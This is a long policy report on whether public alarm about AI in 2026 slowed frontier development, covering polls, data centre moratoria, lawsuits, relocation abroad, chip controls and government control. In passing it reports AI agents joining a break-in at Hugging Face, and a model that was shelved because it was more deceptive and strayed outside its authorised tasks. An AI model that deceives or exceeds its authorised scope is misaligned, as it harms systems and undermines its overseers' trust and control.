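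| Fox News | 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the United States moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September, 2,051 adults | Should American AI companies stop development, slow it down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September, 1,202 adults | The same four choices, but for "powerful AI systems", with any halt or slowdown lasting "until their safety can be evaluated" | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) | Not published | Not published |
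| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the United States developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October, 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The highest and lowest figures come from polls taken less than two weeks apart. CBS News and Quinnipiac offered similar choices, but Quinnipiac gave people a reason for the halt and a condition for ending it. Support for stopping altogether was 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll and 12 percent in the CBS poll. Different samples may explain part of the gap. The rest suggests that many people would accept powerful AI if somebody checked it first, as patients frightened by CT scans accepted safer scanners. That sounds closer to Britain's licence for embryo research than to a ban.

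We can't tell from the polls whether alarm grew during the year, because Fox News asked about the use of AI and The Economist about its advance. The difference between 59 and 71 percent may come from the wording. People did have new reasons to worry. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Hendrix also mentions intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta.

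Worry about AI is widespread, but it may not decide many votes. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's tracking poll of the issues Americans consider most important. McGuire expects it to dominate the 2028 presidential election, as more voters lose work to it. For now, few Americans think either main party has an advantage on AI, according to AP-NORC results reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half felt the same about competing with China. People under 30 were more worried than people over 60. This would support Geoffrey Miller's forecast that stigma will drive researchers away, since AI companies hire so many young people.

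Americans are unusually worried about AI compared with people in other countries. The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with a median of 34 percent across 25 countries and 16 percent in South Korea. Pew did not survey China, but a 2024 Ipsos survey, reproduced in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, found that 83 percent of people in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample came from an online panel, which tends to leave out poorer and rural people, but the gap is too wide for sampling alone to explain. Neither survey asked how fast AI should develop. Miller's forecast required a backlash in both countries, and these figures show one only in the United States.

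### New York, Texas and the county boards

Opponents have had the most success against data centres. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, identified 843 groups opposing data centres in 49 states. One petition against a data centre project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures.

Much of this opposition is about electricity bills, water and land use rather than AI itself, and some residents would object just as strongly to an aluminium smelter. These complaints are easier to satisfy, because a company can pay for its own power station or use less water. Part of the opposition's effect on AI therefore comes from these local concerns rather than from alarm about AI.

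New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on 14 July 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered officials to stop issuing permits for new data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, unless the application was already complete. Hochul said data centres threatened to raise utility bills and deplete natural resources. The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June, with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Hochul's pause can end early if officials finish the new rules, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

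The order probably hurt AI companies very little. New York has the second-highest commercial electricity prices in North America and, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), had not attracted the biggest data centres. Developers had asked for nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections there, but Bisnow values the state's planned projects at only $10 billion. American projects cancelled early in 2026 would have cost about $12 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 12 gigawatts would cost more than $140 billion, so most of the requests were probably speculative.

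The pause in Texas covers much more. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until regulators had audited the data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid, and nobody could say how long that would take, according to ABC13 Houston's *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026). Abbott gave grid reliability as his reason. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that the order could delay about 300 large data centres but does not apply to many other projects. In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits. Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026) describes this as one of several attempts to slow construction before the November election.

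Other states have mostly held back. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have stopped a data centre in a town that had lost its mill. Cities and counties have been bolder, and by August most states had at least one that had moved to pause construction (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). After the midterm elections, *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity* (Stock and Thornton, 2026) reported that two-fifths of the country's planned capacity was in states that wanted a pause.

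### Cancelled, delayed or rebuilt?

Some published totals combine delays with cancellations, which makes them hard to compare. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* report counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. Heatmap News' *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) counted only cancellations and found at least 20, worth $41.7 billion. If the two counts cover much the same projects, opposition had delayed about two-thirds of the $130 billion in investment and cancelled the rest.

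One project in Florida made up almost a third of the cancelled investment. Its developers planned to spend up to $13.5 billion on a one-gigawatt data centre near Port St. Lucie. They offered to build their own water supply and to set the buildings far enough back that drivers would not see them. The planning board still voted against the project, and the developers withdrew in February after Governor Ron DeSantis proposed state regulation of AI.

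Cancellations have since increased. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers had abandoned at least $260 billion of investment by early October after sustained local opposition, about half of it between July and September. About half of the projects that met a local backlash during the year were canceled. The climate company Relae counted 16 stopped projects worth $64 billion between July and September, up from seven a year earlier. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) reports that local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five.

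Relae's $64 billion is half of Heatmap's figure for the quarter. Heatmap searched financial records as well as public ones, and only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned cost, so a count that relied on announcements would miss a lot. The direction of the trend also depends on the source. Data Center Watch's total for blocked and delayed projects fell to $68 billion in the second quarter, when it counted 45 such projects.

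Some of the cancelled projects would have failed without any opposition. *There Are Signs of Serious Trouble in the Data Center Industry* (Christian, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that 47 large projects had fallen through by October, partly because of high interest rates and nervous bond investors. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein thought only about 35 percent of planned data centres were feasible. If the $260 billion of projects in Heatmap's count were typical, opposition stopped about $91 billion of investment that would otherwise have happened.

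However, the counts of cancellations leave out projects that companies never proposed because local opposition or restrictions deterred them. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments from Alaska to Florida restricting data centres before any developer has applied.

These totals don't show where developers went next, so the share of cancelled capacity that companies rebuilt in another state is unknown. A developer whose application is rejected will usually look for another county if a customer is waiting, and demand is high. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE: Record Data Center Construction Fails to Ease Capacity Crunch*, reports that only 1.4 percent of space in the main markets was vacant in the first half of 2026. In late November, customers were still taking new capacity as soon as it was ready, according to Cawley (2026), in *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*.

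There are signs that data centre construction is moving, but not that opposition is the cause. Atlanta overtook Northern Virginia, long the largest data centre market in the world, in the amount under construction. But developers also choose sites for their power and fibre-optic cables, and people in Georgia have been fighting data centres too. The national construction record is weak evidence that rejected projects are being built elsewhere, because the industry was growing so fast that it could have set a record even if every rejected project had been abandoned.

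Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* lists about $3 trillion of American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030. If Bernstein's 35 percent applies to these, about $1.05 trillion is realistic. The $91 billion in cancellations would then remove about 9 percent of that investment, or a little over 4 percent if developers rebuilt half of it elsewhere in the country. Both estimates are rough because they depend on one firm's opinion, and the second also depends on an assumed displacement share. They cover only cancellations up to early October, when the year's total was still rising.

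Developers may find it harder to move data center projects from one state to another. A developer turned away in New York could once have gone to Texas, but a national moratorium would close every state. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one, and Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the House Rules Committee, joined other leading House Democrats in calling for one after the midterms. Developers could still build abroad, although Data Center Watch has found similar campaigns against data centers in Europe, Australia and South Africa.

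### Washington says no

President Trump has refused to slow AI down. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September, adding that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead. In March the White House had published a plan for AI legislation that, in McGuire's summary, focused on overriding state rules while supporting some federal protections for children. AP-NORC found that 67 percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

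The most restrictive bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). It has not become law, and it has little chance with Trump in office. Casar seems to agree, since by November he was describing a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

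Some of the pressure has come from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories wanted these tools to be ready before governments needed them, but the letter did not ask for an immediate halt. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him.

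Amodei, who opposes a general pause, set out the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Laboratories would have to assess their models' risks, admit outside evaluators and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If such models arrived every six months and the company could do nothing useful during the wait, each cycle would lengthen by a third to a half. The delay would be shorter because engineers would keep working with the older model, but it would still slow development substantially at a time when AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code.

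David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers on AI, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that large companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. Clancy's finding that restrictions tend to spare the leaders somewhat supports that suspicion, although Amodei's waiting period would bind the leaders first.

It is doubtful that public alarm caused any of this. The executives' calls came after a summer of incidents with AI agents, which frightened the public as well. Executives who saw such an incident from the inside could have reached the same view regardless of public opinion. The public may have had more influence on politicians. The Washington Post, as Hendrix quotes it, reported that Democrats had "seized on" Trump's resistance to regulation as a line of attack in the midterms.

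### Two lawsuits in November

Opponents who couldn't win in Washington went to court. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's laws against unfair business practices (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, November 2026). Their evidence includes the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Google released a new model six days after the suit was filed.

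California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, is narrower and concerns the break-in at Hugging Face. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack. California alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

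Both cases are too recent to have slowed anything. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers at little cost, but AI is OpenAI's whole business, so a suit like California's is more likely to make it spend money on safeguards than to make it stop. The nonprofits' suit could have a much larger effect if it succeeded, because a single order would bind five frontier companies, but a judge would have to interpret a consumer protection law very broadly to issue one.

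### The model OpenAI held back

The most visible delay at the frontier came from a company's own tests. In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

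Public pressure may have contributed to OpenAI's decision, which came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in and two weeks after Amodei's call for a slowdown, when another rogue agent would have been very damaging. But the company had enough reason to act without that pressure. A model that deceives its users is a bad product, and one that ignores its instructions could expose OpenAI to lawsuits. OpenAI has given no sign that polls or protests affected the decision. The demonstration outside its developer conference in San Francisco took place on 29 September, the day after the news broke.

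To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare this model with one that had similar test results but that OpenAI released without public attention. No such comparison is public. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases, so the delay was probably not a one-off. If the company tightened those requirements because of the summer's incidents, the incidents caused the delay, and public alarm at most strengthened the company's resolve. Something similar happened at UCLA, where a death in a laboratory changed chemists' behaviour with little involvement from the wider public.

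In any case, the delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Shelving a model also doesn't stop the research behind it, and OpenAI went on using stronger systems in private while the public waited. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026) that on 6 October, about a week after the news, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released.

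### Progress during the backlash

Frontier AI advanced quickly throughout autumn 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, as Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). The models also improved substantially. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

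Research results also suggest that public alarm has not slowed the most advanced AI by much, since a large slowdown should have shown up in them. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). McGuire cites two studies that found that the abilities of the best models have doubled about every four months since 2024, and that the pace is increasing.

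Investors have not stopped funding AI either. Heatmap expects the largest American technology companies to spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026. In *Reports: Data Center Expansion Finds Its Contours*, Vincent (2026) found in August that construction and investment were still accelerating. Some investors have become nervous, and shares in the data centre company CoreWeave fell by more than 27 percent in one month last autumn. But Christian attributes the strain to interest rates, slow revenue and careless planning as well as to opposition. There is no sign yet of the shame that Miller thought would drive investors away.

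The same seems true of staff. The employees who signed the July letter expressed their alarm publicly while still working at AI companies. Most of the researchers Kempner surveyed also stayed in their field.

Building sites are the only input to AI that opponents have clearly restricted, and today's models would show little of the effect because a large data centre takes years to plan and build. Companies trained the models of autumn 2026 on chips in buildings that local officials had mostly approved before the backlash became strong. In July, Patrizio (2026) reported in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the capacity due that year could be late. The recent refusals can explain little of that delay, because projects so close to opening usually have their permits. Reactor openings after Chernobyl lagged behind orders in the same way.

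The effect of the cancellations should therefore appear from about 2027, and it could be considerable. At $12 billion per gigawatt, the $260 billion of projects that developers abandoned in 2026 would have provided about 22 gigawatts, about twice the 10.9 gigawatts that CBRE counted across all the main markets in the first half of the year. Many of the abandoned projects were speculative and developers will revive others, so the real loss will be much smaller. Companies can also respond to a shortage by moving compute from customers to training, in which case users would notice the shortage before researchers did.

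Opponents of data centres have made them slower and more expensive to build in parts of the United States. Safety tests have delayed at least one model by a month or two, and public pressure may have played a part, though this is unproven. Frontier progress has not visibly slowed. It might have been slightly faster in a country that welcomed data centres and ignored rogue agents, but any such difference is too small to detect when scores on a hard test can rise sixteenfold in thirteen months.

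## Could a restricted AI project move abroad?

If one county rejects a data centre, the developer can try another, but a national halt on training frontier models would force an AI company to look abroad. Whether it could move depends on the three conditions for regulatory arbitrage that O'Brien-Udry and Pratt applied to gene research: high returns, different national rules, and freedom to move.

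Investors have kept funding AI through the backlash, which suggests that they expect high returns. Rules also differ between countries. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their dangers, while Congress has passed no comparable law. If Congress ordered a halt to AI development, the United States would have the stricter rules, and companies would look for a country that had not done the same.

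How freely a frontier project could move abroad is harder to judge, because it needs several things that take very different amounts of time to relocate. The times in the table are rough estimates. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

| Input | Time needed to move it | Who can best stop it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Months, or no time at all if they work remotely | The home country, by restricting work for foreigners; the destination, by refusing visas |
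| Model weights | Minutes or hours | The home country, until somebody publishes or steals them |
| Chips | Weeks or months | The United States |
| Electricity | Years, because the destination has to build new supply | The destination |
| Capital | Days | The investor's home country |

### People and weights

Companies can move researchers in large groups. In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked 700 to 800 employees in China, most of them engineers working on AI and cloud computing, to consider transferring to other countries. Microsoft did this because of tension between the United States and China, not alarm about AI, but a company moving abroad to avoid a moratorium could make its staff the same offer.

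Governments have sometimes stopped experts from taking their skills abroad. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt note that after the Second World War the United States put visa and travel restrictions on scientists with nuclear weapons expertise. In October 2022 it went further and barred American citizens and residents, even those already living in China, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips unless they had a licence. A similar rule could cover AI research, though it would be hard to enforce against someone writing code at home for a foreign employer.

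Model weights are even easier to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which a fast commercial connection (ten gigabits a second) can transfer in under 15 minutes. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, just before companies had to comply.

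A licence cannot recall model weights that a company has already published. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later it ranked first among open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. A researcher who left the United States with only a laptop could therefore start from a model nearly as good as the ones left behind, but building a better one would take a great many chips.

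### Chips need American permission

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. In 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to sell the most advanced ones to China. President Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, saying Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 percent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026).

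The most recent rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened controls by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. An American laboratory that faced restrictions at home could therefore still send chips to a data centre in Malaysia, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore.

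The same rule requires a licence for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, wherever the data centres are. It covers only customers from China and other countries under an American arms embargo, so it doesn't stop an American laboratory from renting hardware abroad, as Nora Belrose expected illegal laboratories to do during a pause. But it shows that the United States can regulate who uses its chips after they leave the country, and a government serious about a pause could extend the rule to American companies.

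Enforcement of chip export controls has been poor. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, when it had no customers and almost no money. It then obtained billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Suppliers needed no licence to sell to it because on paper it was not Chinese. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

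Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He also said that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He gave no figure for the number of chips involved, so nobody outside the investigations can say how much of China's computing power is smuggled. A secret project could evidently obtain chips in large numbers, and it might have two or three years before anyone stopped it.

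On 20 November Trump also promised "a tremendous tax" on American companies that put data centres in other countries, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). He admitted that he had not yet told his officials. His only example was an unnamed company that wanted to build in Finland, where Google had announced €13 billion of investment in September (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). At the same press conference he urged Americans to demand money from data centre developers instead of turning them away. A president who wants to keep AI in the country has reason to overrule local opponents and to stop companies from moving abroad in response to that opposition. The tax may never become policy, but companies still need their own government's tolerance to build abroad.

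### How much could China and the Gulf take on?

Even without these legal obstacles, a restricted project would need a country that could host it. China has the researchers and the electricity, but it lacks chips. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's main advantage over the United States is its rapid construction of power plants.

The best measurement of the shortage comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw. They used sales figures for Huawei's chips to infer which ones were probably there,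 and concluded that the site had the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip often used as a standard for comparison.

That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is indirect and ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, each worth about three-quarters of an H100. Even if all of them had been in one place, they would have had only three-fifths of the capacity of Colossus 2. China also has older Huawei chips and a large but unknown number from Nvidia.

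Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will produce only about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they think export controls make it unlikely to catch up by 2030. One bottleneck is the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China itself could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

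American policy could change China's supply of computing power faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies are also building larger sites. Gerke's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that the laboratory DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt-scale cluster, which would use several times as much power as the AI buildings at Horinger.

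If the United States slowed down, China could not simply absorb the lost work, because its laboratories already want more chips than they can get. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because demand at home exceeded supply. A third country that wanted to host a frontier project without American permission would therefore also have trouble buying chips from Huawei.

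The Gulf states are in the opposite position, because they get Nvidia's best chips, but only with Washington's approval. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 is building the first gigawatt with American partners. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in October that the first 200 megawatts should start operating this year. Power may become a constraint there too, because at full size the campus could use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

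The chip licences are small compared with the Gulf companies' plans. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). Humain had said the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. By Epoch's conversion, 35,000 Blackwells have about as much computing power as 87,500 H100s, so a single American licence let each company buy slightly more computing power than Huawei has at Horinger. Washington relaxed its restrictions on the Emirates further in July 2026.

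Even if developers filled the finished Abu Dhabi campus with projects moved from the United States, it would replace less than a quarter of the roughly 22 gigawatts they abandoned there in 2026 after local opposition. The 200 megawatts due this year would replace about 1 percent. Both shares overstate relocation, because the two governments announced the campus before most of the American backlash and would have wanted it anyway.

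So far, money has moved from abroad into American AI. Gulf funds are reportedly discussing a share in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If a halt made American AI companies unattractive, those funds could quickly put the money into projects in the Gulf, though the projects would still need Nvidia's chips.

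### Why slowing the leader may slow its followers

The relocation argument usually assumes that foreign rivals would keep advancing at the same speed if the leader stopped. But some of them may be advancing faster because they can copy the leader's models through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers, often including the steps of reasoning. This is much cheaper than discovery because the stronger model's developer has already paid to find out what works. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones.

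A laboratory that depends on distilling other laboratories' models would slow down if those laboratories did. As an invented example, suppose that a Chinese laboratory gets 40 percent of its progress from copying American models and the rest from its own research. If American progress fell by half, the Chinese laboratory's progress would fall by 20 percent. If copying supplied 80 percent of its progress, the fall would be 40 percent. The effect would be delayed, because a laboratory some months behind could keep learning from existing American models until it caught up with them.

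This would reduce but not remove the harm that Belrose expected from a one-sided pause. In both examples the follower slows less than the leader, so the American lead would still shrink while AI development slowed worldwide. People who mainly fear powerful AI and people who mainly fear Chinese AI would judge that outcome very differently.

The effect also depends on the kind of restriction. A rule that let companies train new models but not release them would cut followers off from the new outputs, while the leader's own research continued. A ban on training would also stop the leader's research. A ban on release might slow followers nearly as much as a ban on training.

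Sources disagree about how much Chinese AI progress depends on distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026) reports that on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of copying American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.

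Each side has an interest in its own answer. If Chinese laboratories mostly copy, American export controls look more successful and Chinese engineers less impressive. The claim that distillation explains nearly everything is hard to believe, because Chinese laboratories have published methods of their own. DeepSeek's 2025 account of how it trained its R1 model to reason was useful enough that researchers in other countries began trying to reproduce the work. A fair test would compare Chinese progress before and after American companies stopped the copying, which they have not managed to do.

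### Companies that threatened to leave

AI companies have often said that strict rules would drive them out. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave, and it later opened offices in Dublin and Paris.

Companies have been more willing to withhold products. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the privacy regulator objected to its handling of personal data. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for images and text in the EU because European regulators were unpredictable. It did not close its AI research laboratory in Paris over the dispute. Europeans lost access to a model, but how fast Meta developed new ones did not depend on that access.

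The AI Act gives companies little reason to move research abroad. It applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the model was developed, and it largely exempts research done before a model goes on sale. A laboratory that moved from Paris to Boston would still have to obey the Act to sell in Europe, and if it was willing to give up European customers, it could stay in Paris. A ban on training, by contrast, would restrict the research itself, as Germany's law did with new stem cell lines. The European cases are therefore weak evidence about how companies would respond to a halt.

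OpenAI gave a similar warning in 2024, when it said that SB 1047, a proposed California safety law, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, answered that companies could not avoid the law by moving, because it covered anyone doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so neither claim was tested. He signed a milder law a year later, and OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco.

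In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if officials blocked the company's restructuring plan. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. When California's attorney general accepted a revised plan the following month, he listed a commitment to remain in the state as one of the concessions he had won. A threat to leave can help a company negotiate even if it would not carry it out, so the number of such threats is weak evidence of how much work would move.

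The clearest example of an AI company leaving a country is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025, apparently to get easier access to American investors and technology. Meta agreed to buy it that December, and in January the Chinese commerce ministry began to examine whether the deal broke export rules. Public alarm had nothing to do with the move. Manus could leave quickly because it built its product on other companies' models and had no large data centre to move, but the Chinese government still tried to keep control of it. No leading laboratory seems to have moved frontier research out of a country to escape safety rules.

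### Could shared alarm bring the rules together?

Companies would have less reason to move if other countries imposed the same restrictions. Governments adopted similar rules on edited embryos without a treaty, and a company looking for a permissive country found hardly any. Rules on AI are nowhere near that uniform, though the incidents of 2026 have led to several proposals.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later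 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI's risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

Neither proposal has yet changed the rules anywhere that a frontier project might go. The Paris Call may have more effect through its companies than through its countries, because a promise by OpenAI or Anthropic would still apply if the company moved, while Canada's would not bind a company that left Canada. But the wording is loose enough that a company could keep the promise and change very little.

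A worldwide agreement may also be unnecessary. One permissive government could undo other countries' restraint on embryo editing, because almost any country could host it. But very few countries could host the training of a frontier model, and most of those would need chips that the United States controls. If the United States and China adopted and enforced similar limits, an AI company would have almost nowhere to go, even if no other government acted.

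At his press conference on 20 November, Trump said that he and President Xi Jinping had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, though, as Stan notes, he gave no details. Public alarm does little to push the two governments toward such an agreement, because surveys find much more of it in the United States than in China. Chinese leaders might still want limits if they feared losing control of their own systems. They might also want limits if they thought a pause would give Huawei time to catch up, but American negotiators would then have a reason to refuse.

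## Is alarm pushing AI into government hands?

A frontier AI project would struggle to leave the United States, but the American government could take control of it without moving it. Nationalisation usually means that a state seizes a company, but governments also have many milder powers. For example, officials can decide what a company may release while it keeps its name, staff and shareholders. The table lists these powers roughly from weakest to strongest.

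| Form of control | What the government can do | Example from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prerelease review | Test a model before the public can use it | The June 2026 executive order, which asks companies to take part |
| Release control | Delay or restrict a finished model | A temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 |
| Procurement conditions | Refuse to buy unless the company accepts certain terms | The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic |
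| Equity stakes | Share in the profits and, with enough votes, direct the company | A stake in the chip maker Intel; proposals for AI companies |
| Compelled production | Order a company to supply the government | A reported threat against Anthropic |
| State-run laboratory | Choose the research and direct the researchers | The Genesis Mission, in part |

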